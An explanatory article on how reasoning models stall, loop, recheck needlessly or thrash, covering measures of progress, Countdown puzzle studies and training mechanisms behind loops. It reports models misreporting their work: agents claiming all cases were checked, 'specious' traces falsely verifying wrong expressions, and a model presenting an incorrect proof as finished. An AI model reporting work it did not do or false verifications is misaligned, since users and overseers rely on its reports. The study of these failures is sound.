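# Apparent progress without advancement in reasoning models

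## What is a reasoning model, and what counts as progress?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought, and the complete chain from one run a trace. On a hard mathematics problem, a trace can run to more than a hundred thousand words or word fragments. Most of it looks like work, with the model splitting the problem into cases, counting them, collecting results and checking them again. These steps often bring the model closer to a solution, but sometimes there is a stall, a stretch in which the model keeps writing new steps without making progress on some stated measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of AI capabilities and risks, lists unproductive and repetitive chains of thought among the ways reasoning systems fail.

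Stalls are hard to recognise because their text can look the same as that of a slow, necessary calculation. Telling them apart requires some idea of how a model produces text and a definition of progress that does not depend on how busy the text looks.

### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word and sometimes part of one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the size of a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. Writing out intermediate steps can therefore help by giving the model more computation before it has to answer and by putting partial results where later steps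 can use them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light, up high until ground and dry until drowned. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and then interprets each clue to fit that answer. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before choosing coffee beans.

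The software picks each token using a setting called the temperature, T. It divides every token's score z by T before converting the scores to probabilities, so token i gets the probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's learned probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5 a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. As T approaches zero, the top token gets nearly all the probability. In the limit, called greedy decoding, the software always picks the top token, so the trace doesn't depend on chance. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) includes greedy decoding among the settings it compares. The documentation for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, warns against greedy decoding in the models' thinking mode because it can lead to "endless repetitions", and recommends T = 0.6.

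Much of a model's skill at reasoning comes from a late stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how this was done for the model R1-Zero, which produced 16 attempts at each question. A program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran submitted code against test cases, and gave a second, equally weighted reward for correct formatting. The training algorithm subtracted the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation, then made attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training,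 and the average response grew steadily longer. The team did not constrain the reasoning itself, so a trace that reaches the right answer after four unnecessary rechecks receives the same reward as one that reaches it directly.

Researchers use probes, rollouts and forced answers to learn more about a model's reasoning than its written trace shows. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from the model's activations, the large arrays of intermediate numbers it produces while computing each token. A rollout is one continuation sampled from a partial trace, and many rollouts from the same point show where the trace would tend to lead. A forced answer is the answer the model gives when researchers cut its reasoning off at a chosen point. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) collected forced answers every 512 tokens. Each time,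 they closed the reasoning in a separate branch and asked for an answer of at most 48 tokens, while the original trace continued unchanged.

Rollouts and forced answers can disagree. At 90 points where a small model already had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting a wrong answer into its reasoning. Forced answers taken immediately afterwards were correct only 32.2% of the time, but rollouts from the same points ended correctly 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the false sentence. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which gave one model partial traces from another, found a similar gap on AIME problems and logic puzzles, where forced answers stayed poor until late in the trace. A wrong forced answer halfway through is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning has made no progress.

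### Three measures of progress

**The chance of success.** Let P_t be the probability that a rollout from step t ends in the correct answer. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, call this quantity the potential of the partial trace. Hou, Li and You (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space*, define the progress of a single step as the change it makes, P_t − P_(t−1). Over a trace of N steps these changes add up to the total change:

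(P_1 − P_0) + (P_2 − P_1) + … + (P_N − P_(N−1)) = P_N − P_0

Each intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If a model starts with a 0.25 chance of answering correctly and finishes with the right answer, its steps contributed a total of 0.75, regardless of how many there were.

In one example from Hou and colleagues, a small model had to add the number of four-digit odd numbers to the number of four-digit multiples of 5. The step that produced the total, 6300, scored +0.1. The model then rederived one of the two counts, recounted the four-digit numbers and confirmed the sum, and each of these steps scored 0.0. These scores are imprecise because they rest on 10 rollouts per point. At a true chance of 0.25, the standard error is about 0.14 with 10 rollouts, compared with about 0.04 with the 128 that Bachmann and colleagues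 used.

P_t can stay flat even when the model is doing necessary work. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a long multiplication that the model performs reliably. Rollouts from before the multiplication succeed as often as rollouts from after it, so P_t does not change, even though the model cannot skip the multiplication. Similarly, if a model always solves a problem, P_t equals 1 throughout and every step scores zero.

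There is also a mathematical reason not to expect P_t to climb steadily. P_t is a forecast of how the trace will end, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the next revision of an exact forecast can't be predictable. If the forecast were bound to rise, it should have been higher already. Averaged over all the steps the model might write next, P_(t+1) therefore equals P_t, which makes the sequence a martingale. This is compatible with a proof by Bachmann and colleagues that the average P_t never falls along traces that end correctly. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, P_t goes from 0.25 to 1 on a quarter of the traces and to 0 on the rest, so the average over all of them stays at 0.25. Even among correct traces on AIME 2024, only 15% to 45%, depending on the model, met Bachmann and colleagues' criterion for a steadily rising curve. Some stayed near zero until a jump at the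 very end, which Bachmann and colleagues attribute almost entirely to lucky guesses.

P_t also doesn't capture how probability shifts among the wrong answers. A model could rule out a dozen wrong answers and move their probability onto another wrong answer, and P_t would stay the same. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracks the probability of every possible final answer after each step, including the correct one, whose probability is P_t.

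**The share of work done.** Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, borrow a definition from research on search algorithms, where progress is the number of positions examined so far divided by the number the search will examine in total. For a trace that has reached k tokens, it becomes

k / (k + expected remaining length)

with rollouts supplying the estimate of what remains. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to compute it, which suits a progress bar, and the same team trained models to print one. But it measures nearness to the end of the text, and a text can end in a wrong answer. The fraction also creeps upward by itself. If a model is always 1,000 tokens from finishing, its share of work done is 0.5 after 1,000 tokens and 0.9 after 9,000, although the remaining work has not shrunk.

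A token's position in a trace can also be mistaken for progress when researchers study a model's activations. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained probes to identify which tenth of a trace a token came from, and the best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They caution that the labels were based only on position, so the probe may have detected little more than how many tokens came before.

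**The state of the task.** A program or a person can measure progress by inspecting the task itself, for example which tests the code passes, which lines of a proof hold, or which cases a list covers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) built an artificial task in which small models had to get from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a goal at the end of one spoke. An observer could label precisely which moves made progress and which returned to the start. Ordinary problems seldom allow such precise labelling. An answer key or a test suite, like those used in DeepSeek's training, checks finished work but does not assess a half-formed proof.

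### An invented example with fifty cases

In an invented example, a model must check 50 cases, record a result for each, and then combine the results with a formula. It checks the individual cases easily but gets the formula right only one time in four. As the trace grows, the model reports that it has checked 10 cases, then 20, 30 and 40, but rollouts from each of these points give an estimate of P_t near 0.25.

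Two very different traces fit that description: one in which every case is new, and one in which the model examined ten cases and then kept repeating them, adding to its tally each time. Suppose rollouts from the repeating trace would stop repeating cases, finish the 40 missing ones and arrive at the same formula with the same probability. The share of work done, counted in cases instead of tokens, is then as follows.

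| Cases reported | P_t in both traces | New cases: left to do | New cases: share done | Repeated cases: left to do | Repeated cases: share done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 30 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.50 |

P_t cannot distinguish the two traces because all the difficulty is in a formula that neither has reached. The number of cases left shrinks in the real search but stays at 40 in the stall, so it can be used to tell them apart. The share done is less useful because it also rises in the stall, from 0.20 to 0.50, as repeated cases are counted as work done. An outside check that ticks distinct cases off a list of 50 is enough to tell which trace is stalled.

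Which measure is useful depends on the assumptions. If the rollouts could not break out of the repetition, P_t would fall towards zero and reveal the stall. If the model misread the problem and drew up the wrong 50 cases, it would still complete the list and reduce the remaining work to zero. Only P_t, which depends on the correct answer, would show that the effort was wasted. A claim that a model has stalled is therefore incomplete without the measure on which progress stopped.

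### Stalls, redundant work and false reports

The repeating trace stalls before reaching any answer. Pipis and colleagues describe a real example in which a small open model, running with greedy decoding, had to pair the letters A to L into six two-letter words and find a probability. It counted the possible pairings correctly, rederived several times that each word is a sorted pair, and then got stuck repeating one statement. Cutting off such a trace saves computation but leaves the problem unsolved.

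Redundant work starts once the model has the answer, as with the rechecks of 6300. Continuing from there usually leaves the answer unchanged. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which a small model gave the correct answer when forced to answer, and sampled four rollouts from each. All four rollouts kept the answer at 348 of these points, and continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Redundant work therefore mostly wastes tokens. It is easier to identify afterwards, because the model has no answer key while it works, and a recheck that changes nothing might have caught an error.

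Some traces fall between the two. In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave Japanese children's riddles to a range of models. In some traces, the model wrote down the correct answer, kept searching and finished with a wrong one. This pattern accounted for 5% to 39% of wrong answers in the four models whose traces they could analyse. They counted any literal appearance of the right answer in the trace, so some of these may be passing mentions that the model never treated as a serious candidate.

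A model can falsely report that it has finished a task, however much real progress it has made. Suppose the model in the invented example examines 40 new cases and then announces that it has examined all 50. It never stalled, but its announcement is false. False reports matter most for agents, models that use tools to work on a task over many turns, because a user may read the agent's progress report and never open its log. An overclaim is a report of work that the log shows the agent did not do, and finding one requires comparing the report with the log.

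### Why researchers call these failures metacognitive

Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking "metacognition". *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) adapts a two-level scheme from the psychologists Nelson and Narens, in which an object level does the task and a meta level oversees it. The meta level receives information about the work (monitoring) and sends back instructions (control). In Meta-R1, one language model solves the problem while a second inspects portions of the first model's trace for lack of progress, loops and erratic changes of strategy, and inserts advice when it finds them. When the solver uses up its budget of steps, the system forces an answer.

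Mizumoto and colleagues use the word in a functional sense, to mean monitoring, evaluation and stopping, and explicitly exclude subjective awareness. In that sense, a stall before an answer is a failure of monitoring, because the trace makes no progress and nothing in the process changes its course. Passing over a correct candidate and claiming to have finished 50 cases after finishing 40 are both failures of evaluation. Rechecking a settled answer is a failure to stop. An observer can measure all of these behaviours without taking a view on whether the model has experiences.

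Dong and colleagues make a stronger claim, that current reasoning models lack a meta level altogether, but their experiments support a narrower one. With a second model supervising it, a 14-billion-parameter solver used 7,899 tokens per AIME problem instead of 11,099, and its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 66.7%, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Outside supervision shortened the reasoning, but the results don't show how much the solver was already monitoring itself.

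## What does stalled reasoning look like on the page?

A second model that watches for stalls, like the one in Meta-R1, needs a description of what to look for. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave one to GPT-5, which labelled traces from smaller open models. GPT-5 had to call a trace stagnant if, for three or more paragraphs or steps in a row, the smaller model rewrote one equation in different forms, alternated between two approaches without ruling anything out, retested values it had already dealt with, or restated the goal at length without deriving anything. A long derivation did not count as a loop if it was still moving towards a solution.

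### Restating, switching and rechecking

In the shortest example in those instructions, a model writes x = 5 − y, then y = 5 − x, then x + y = 5. The three lines look like algebra, but they are the same equation rearranged. Determining x and y would require a second, independent fact, such as x − y = 1.

A real case appears in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), the company's report on its tests of that model. The model was trying to evaluate an integral, I, and wrote:

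I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4)

Multiplying out the bracket gives I = π²/3 − π²/3 + I, or I = I, which is true for any value of the integral. The bracket equals (π²/3 − I)/4, so the model had taken one relation, rearranged it and substituted it back into itself. It wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!", which suggests it had done this before.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues give a longer example of switching between methods. The problem is to count the pairs of integers that satisfy x² + xy + y² = 91. Treated as a quadratic in x, the equation has integer solutions only if 364 − 3y² is a perfect square, which limits y to the 23 values from −11 to 11. The model mentions testing them one by one but tries remainders on division by 3 instead. It then goes back to the perfect-square condition, swaps x and y, and tries remainders on division by 4 and by 8. None of these tests eliminates any value of y, so all 23 candidates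 remain when the model writes that it is going in circles.

GPT-5 wrote this sample as training data, with instructions to sound logical while failing to make decisive progress. The sample therefore shows what stalled reasoning looks like, but not how often models produce it. Near the end, GPT-5 introduces "a genuinely different route", sets u = 2x + y and v = y, and arrives at u² + 3v² = 364. This is one more restatement, because GPT-5 had already written the perfect-square condition as 3y² + k² = 364, which is the same equation with different letters. The stall ends when GPT-5 tests the 23 values, a plan it had set aside at the start, and finds 24 solutions.

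Retested cases can be just as hard to spot. Since x and y play the same role in this equation, showing that y = 2 gives no solution also rules out x = 2. A model that then tests x = 2 is repeating work, even though the line it writes appears nowhere earlier in the trace.

### Endless attempts, loops and hidden errors

In some traces, the model keeps making attempts that are mostly new. *Knowing When to Quit* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) prints an example from Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with the four basic arithmetic operations to reach a target. The model had to make 168 using each of 58, 89, 15, 47, 37, 84, 86 and 70 exactly once. It split 168 into one pair after another (86 + 82, 70 + 98, 89 + 79) and dropped each pair when it could not build the second number. It later returned to 70 + 98, and the trace contains two remarks that an idea has already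 been tried. The model was still going when it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

The puzzle has a simple solution. The eight numbers add up to 486, which is 318 too many. Subtracting a number instead of adding it lowers the total by twice that number, so the solver needs numbers that add up to 159, and 89 + 70 will do:

58 + 15 + 47 + 37 + 84 + 86 − 89 − 70 = 168

In the trace, the model made many attempts but had no good way to choose among them. Eight numbers can be combined in about 283 billion ways, given 8! orders, 429 ways of placing brackets and 4⁷ choices of operation. Many of these are equivalent, but trying them one at a time still barely narrows the search.

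Word-for-word loops, like the repeated statement in the letter-pairing problem that Pipis and colleagues describe, are the easiest form to recognise. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) found what they call "thinking loops" when they tested 22 models on questions about images and video. They use the loops to explain why the reasoning version of one small model, GLM-4.1V, answered fewer questions correctly (35.4%) than the version that doesn't reason first (36.3%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

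A plausible derivation with a hidden error has none of these symptoms. In another sample that GPT-5 wrote for Dong, Jiang and colleagues, the task is to count the positive integers n for which (n + 1)² + 2016 is a perfect square, m². The trace sets u = m − (n + 1) and v = m + (n + 1), so that uv = 2016. It lists 18 ways to write 2016 as a product of two factors and gives 18 as the answer. But n + 1 equals (v − u)/2, which is a whole number only if both factors are even. Only 12 of the 18 pairs meet that condition. The trace contains no repetition or hesitation. Most of its steps are real progress, and the factorisation is the right idea, so requiring both factors to be even is enough to correct the answer.

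### Futile reasoning in number puzzles

Guan and colleagues used Countdown to test whether models give up on problems they can't solve. The puzzles require no outside knowledge and get harder as numbers are added. The study used puzzles with three to eight numbers, and those with three allow only 192 combinations. It tested five open models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B-A22B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model attempted the puzzles under ordinary conditions and again with an instruction that encouraged it to admit when it couldn't solve one.

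Without that instruction, the models almost never gave up. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed any spontaneous self-doubt, in less than 1% of cases, while Qwen3-8B got more than 65% of the eight-number puzzles wrong. The instruction made Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2 give up more often but had no effect on gpt-oss-120b. On the hardest puzzles, more than 80% of the attempts that should have ended in a refusal still did not.

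The refusal rate is higher elsewhere in the paper, so it is safer to say that models seldom refuse than that they never do. Guan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on puzzles of four, six and eight numbers before training them to refuse, and the models already refused 13.9% and 7.9% of the time, respectively.

Guan and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's refusals with its ability. They sampled several responses to each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solvable for the model if more than half were correct. The model answered a puzzle it could not reliably solve in 20% of cases and refused one it could in 3.4%. Among the easiest puzzles, it refused all those beyond its ability. Among the hardest, it refused only 30% of those beyond its ability, and also 10% of those it could solve. Its attempts at puzzles it could not reliably solve used two to three times as many tokens as its refusals.

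Guan and colleagues call the failed attempts "futile reasoning" and sort them into three patterns.

| Pattern | Share of futile traces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specious reasoning | 57–68% | Target 17: the model uses the number 6 twice, then confirms that it used every number once |
| Endless generation | 30–40% | Target 168: the model tries combinations until it runs out of tokens |
| Degenerate repetition | 13% on the easiest puzzles, 2% on the hardest | Target 275: after more than 50 failed attempts, the model offers an expression worth 280 and asserts that it equals 275 |

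Guan and colleagues read the falling share of repetition as a shift from simple loops to specious reasoning, in which models "fabricate increasingly sophisticated justifications" to keep up an appearance of correctness. The shares don't establish this, because they are percentages of the failures, and failures become far more common as the puzzles grow. If a model fails 10% of easy puzzles and 65% of hard ones, and 13% of the easy failures and 2% of the hard ones are repetitive, then loops occur in about 1.3% of all attempts at both levels. Specious answers may also come from ordinary mistakes rather than fabrication. An expression with eight numbers needs seven operations, while one with three needs two, so there are more chances to make an arithmetic slip or use a number twice.

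The paper's opening example comes from DeepSeek-R1, which had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. The model tried several approaches without success. It then wrote down an expression and stated that its value was 0.3, when the value was actually 0.6. Working out that one expression again would have exposed the error. Guan and colleagues say that the model should have answered "I cannot reach 0.3 with the given numbers". That would have been an accurate report of its attempt, but not of the puzzle, which has a solution:

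(5 + 6 − 8) / (1 + 9) = 3/10

A problem beyond the model's capability may therefore still be solvable. A model that gives up honestly should report that it has not found an answer, without concluding that none exists.

### Which futile traces are stalls?

The example of 0.3 combines a search that found nothing, a wrong expression and a false statement about that expression's value. Guan and colleagues' category doesn't separate these, because it depends on how a trace ends. Their futile rate is the number of wrong responses divided by the total of wrong responses and refusals. The untrained Qwen3-8B answered 59.7% of the puzzles correctly and refused 13.9%, which leaves 26.4% wrong. Its futile rate is therefore 26.4 / (26.4 + 13.9), the reported 65.5%.

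This formula does not depend on the intermediate steps. By this definition, a model that works steadily towards a solution but makes a mistake in its last subtraction has reasoned futilely. The definition excludes a model that repeats itself for 20,000 tokens and then guesses correctly or refuses to answer. The measure is useful for checking whether a user receives a wrong answer or an admission of failure. As a measure of stalling, it includes ordinary mistakes and leaves out stalls that end in a correct answer or a refusal.

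Of the three patterns, degenerate repetition is a stall by definition, since a trace that repeats identical steps makes no progress on the task. The published example is less clear-cut, because it ends with a false claim much like those in the specious group.

Endless generation is a stall if the attempts don't appreciably narrow the search. The trace with the target 168 is a stall because it repeats rejected splits and leaves billions of combinations untried. With only three numbers, though, trying new combinations in order would be a good method, and a trace cut off halfway would be an unfinished search rather than a stall.

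Specious reasoning is a wrong answer, often with a check that should have caught the error but didn't, and is not in itself a stall. A stall may come before it, as the failed approaches in the 0.3 example suggest, but a model can also make a specious error on its first attempt. If only endless and repetitive traces count as stalls, they make up between 32% and 43% of the futile traces. This range is rough because some endless traces are unfinished searches and some specious ones follow a long stall.

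### Answer thrashing

In all these examples the model lacks a correct solution, but Anthropic has also described a case in which the model works out the right answer and then repeatedly writes a different one. It calls this "answer thrashing" and observed it while training Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

In the transcript that Anthropic published, the model had to find S, the area of a triangle. It had reached −½S = −12, and multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24. The model wrote 48, pointed out the discrepancy, worked out 24 again and wrote 48 again. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident" and soon switched to capitals. It wrote that a demon might have possessed it, then that it would accept 48 and move on, and then reversed that decision. The final response correctly derived S = 24 but gave the answer as 48 cm² directly below.

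Anthropic suspects that an error in the training data caused the thrashing. The answer key for this problem wrongly listed 48, so reinforcement learning would have taught the model to answer 48 regardless of what its reasoning showed. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect answer keys.

Two analyses of the model's activations on this transcript support the explanation. The first traced the 48 in the model's writing to a feature, a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a particular concept or output. This feature promoted the output "48" and was already active in the problem statement, before the model began reasoning. The second used an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words. Applied to one token of the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

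Anthropic broadened the explanation two months later in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). That model also thrashed over variable names in code, so a faulty answer key could not be the only cause. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences of text, which can include answers.

Thrashing is very rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's training, which implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 system card also reports that a feature for panic and anxiety was active in 0.5% of training episodes, but many of those were long traces with no expressed distress, so this figure is not a rate of thrashing.

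Anthropic says Mythos Preview recovered "in most cases" but gives no percentage. When it didn't, it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic saw no distressed behaviour of this kind in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect thrashing to be common in deployment for either model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reported that the newer model expressed distress slightly less often during the later stages of training than other recent models. Distress is a broader category than thrashing, so this result does not update the 0.01% figure.

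### Visible conflict and smooth stalls

A better method would not have helped with the triangle, because the model had already completed the derivation. Measured by the state of the task, no work remained, but the chance of success could still have been low. If most rollouts from the middle of that transcript ended in 48, P_t would have been close to zero even though the correct value was on the page.

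Thrashing is also easy to spot. A reader doesn't need an answer key to see that the area can't be both 24 and 48, or that something has gone wrong when a model generates objections to its own typing. The error in the trace that used the number 6 twice is harder to spot because the trace includes a check that wrongly reports that the expression follows the rules. A reader has to go through the numbers to find the mistake. This kind of failure was the most common one in Guan and colleagues' puzzles.

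The tone of a trace is a poor guide to which kind of failure is occurring. After reaching I = I, Claude Opus 4.6 called the integral's symmetry "amazing" while a feature that Anthropic associates with frustration was active. In another trace from Guan and colleagues, a model trying to reach 151 wrote the heading "Final Correct Expression (Verified)" above an expression equal to 155, then noted that this was still not 151.

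A single trace can also change from one kind to the other. Anthropic describes a task in which Mythos Preview needed a command-line tool that returned no output. The model made 847 attempts to get around the fault, called one workaround a "desperate hack" in a code comment, and finally drafted an apology for being unable to answer. The stall was extremely long, but any reader could see it in the text, and the apology was accurate.

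The same model failed less transparently when Anthropic asked it to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. It soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, tried anyway, and wrote several times that it was stuck. It then settled on a trivial version in which the free variables equal zero and went through 56 iterations of it. By the end, it showed no signs of difficulty and confidently presented an incorrect proof as finished.

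## Why does a model keep taking steps that lead nowhere?

During a stall, a model keeps assigning higher probability to unhelpful continuations than to helpful ones. When Claude Mythos Preview went through 56 iterations of a trivial inequality, another iteration was a likely continuation each time one ended. An explanation of stalls therefore has to show where these probabilities come from. Much of the evidence concerns loops, because they are the easiest stalls to count.

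### Loops and imperfect learning

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They classed a response as looping if some 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or word fragments, appeared in it at least 20 times. They set the threshold this high to avoid false alarms. When they required only ten appearances of a 10-gram, the looping rate of one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 4% to 49%, and nearly all the additional responses they read were wrongly flagged, such as a trace that kept using the same long algebraic expression. However, the strict measure misses semantic repetition, in which a model returns to the same ideas in different words.

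All nine models looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B learned by distillation, which means it was trained on traces written by a larger model, in this case QwQ-32B. If the student had reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly, it would loop equally often, so the extra looping must come from errors in what it learned. Those errors don't explain why QwQ-32B itself looped in 4% of its responses.

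Models also tend to loop more on problems they find hard. From each 15-problem exam, the team took the five problems that a model solved most often at a temperature of 0.8 and the five it solved least often. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hard problems and 13% at the easy ones. The only exceptions were Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models, which looped more on problems they could solve. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated a sentence about presenting it in plain text.

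### When the useful step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues offer two explanations of how errors in learning turn into loops. In one, the model chooses between a useful step that is hard to learn and an easy step that repeats earlier work, such as restating a fact.

Suppose the training traces contain n kinds of situation, all equally common. In situation i, the traces take the useful step a_i with probability 1 − p and the easy step a_0 with probability p. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q_0 for the easy step and q_1 to q_n for the useful ones. Training looks for the values that minimise the average of −log(probability given to the step the trace took), which is

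L = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q_1 + … + log q_n)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another cannot reduce L, which requires the ratio of weight to probability to be the same for every step:

p / q_0 = ((1 − p)/n) / q_i

The weights, p and n copies of (1 − p)/n, already add up to 1. The probabilities therefore equal the weights:

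q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n

The easy step keeps its full probability, p, because it is the same in every situation, while the remaining 1 − p is split evenly among the n useful steps that the learner confuses. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step whenever p is greater than (1 − p)/n. With p = 0.3, if the learner confuses two useful steps, each gets 0.35 and greedy decoding still picks one of them. If it confuses three, each gets about 0.23 and greedy decoding picks the easy step, even though the training traces contain a useful step 70% of the time. Pipis and colleagues call this "risk aversion", but the term describes the probabilities, not the model's attitude to risk.

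They tested the idea by training small Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on their star-shaped graph. A start point leads to the centre, and five spokes of four steps each lead from the centre to possible goals. The network receives the start, the goal and a shuffled list of the connections, and has to write out a walk. Steps along a spoke are easy because each point has only one way forward, but at the centre the network has to work out which of the five spokes ends at the goal. Each move in the training walks went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

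A network that cannot tell the spokes apart should give each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than the 0.3 for going back. The trained network behaved much as expected. Under greedy decoding, its walks often shuttled between the start and the centre, and only 5.48% reached the goal, compared with 20% for picking a spoke at random. When the spokes were only two steps long, the same network learned to identify the right one and did not loop. These results come from a corrected version of the paper, for which the team retrained the networks after finding an error in their handling of padding tokens.

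Difficulty also depends on the learner. On the short spokes, a 12-layer network never returned from the centre to the start under greedy decoding, while a two-layer network did so about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network about 53 times. Limited capacity could therefore explain why small models loop more on AIME problems. On the long spokes, even the 12-layer network failed. It was large enough to represent the solution, but training did not find it.

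The letter-pairing trace, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating that each word is a sorted pair, provides some evidence from a real model. Pipis and colleagues cut the trace just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations from the student and 50 from the teacher at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 1 of the student's continuations and 34 of the teacher's contained at least one of the insights needed to solve the problem. This fits the explanation, since the student gave the useful steps far less probability than the teacher did. It doesn't confirm the details, because nobody can list every step available at that point in a real trace or say which ones the student confuses.

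### Returning to the same mistake

The other explanation doesn't require a hard step. In a second set of training walks, each walk picked a spoke at random, followed it to the end and went back to the start if the goal was not there. A perfect learner would give each of the five spokes a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were slightly uneven, and they tended to favour the same spokes each time the walk returned to the start. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable option, so the network's walks kept going down the same one or two spokes. They visited the most-used spoke about 12 times on average and reached the goal only 44% of the time.

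The network's uneven preference among spokes must come partly from what it learned, although writing a spoke's label may also make the network more likely to write it again. Pipis and colleagues found that even the second most probable choice, which greedy decoding never picks, was the same on 60% of consecutive visits to a decision point, compared with 80% for the top choice. When they changed the training walks to lower the probability of any spoke already tried by 0.1, the trained network never revisited a spoke under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

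A third experiment combined the two mechanisms and showed that trying a wrong option can make it more likely to be chosen again. The graph had ten spokes. The training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the nine wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first, all the spokes look the same to the learner. Once a walk has failed on one spoke, that spoke must be one of the four wrong ones used in training, so its estimated probability is 0.125. The remaining 0.875 is split equally among the other nine spokes, which still look alike, giving each about 0.097. The spoke that just failed is now the most probable single choice. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why the trained network visited one spoke about 17 times per walk and reached the goal in only 15% of walks.

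OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would make the last digit zero. The model noticed the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake five more times. From the first contradiction, 19 of 50 student continuations escaped the error at a temperature of 0.7, while all 50 of the teacher's did.

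### What a higher temperature changes

A higher temperature makes loops rarer because it makes the model choose less probable steps more often. The star graph shows the size of this effect, assuming that at T = 1 the probability of going back is 0.3 and the probability of taking each of the five spokes is 0.14.

| Temperature | Probability of going back | Probability of the correct spoke |
|---|---|---|
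| Near 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

At T = 0.2, a walk with these probabilities would go back about nine times before leaving the centre along a spoke. The trained network, which can also use the history of the walk, averaged about six.

Even at T = 1, the correct spoke has a probability of only 0.14, although the training walks took it 70% of the time, so the network still has to find it by luck. Pipis and colleagues measured how much this lengthens walks on a version of the task whose training walks sometimes explored wrong spokes and took the correct one half the time. A perfect learner would need two visits to the centre, on average, to pick the correct spoke, while a network giving it a probability of 0.14 would need about seven. At T = 1, the trained network averaged 67.4 steps per walk, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner,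 and reached the goal within the token limit on 72% of its walks.

When the errors in learning are small, raising the temperature is a good remedy. In the experiment where all five spokes were equally likely, walks at T = 1 were as long as those of a perfect learner, and about 99% reached the goal. Real models look more like the harder case, since OpenThinker3's traces remained longer than its teacher's even at temperatures where looping had largely disappeared. Pipis and colleagues (ICML 2026) suggest making training examples easier for small models to learn from, for example by adding short hints where the teacher's traces are hardest for the student to predict.

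### How a loop sustains itself

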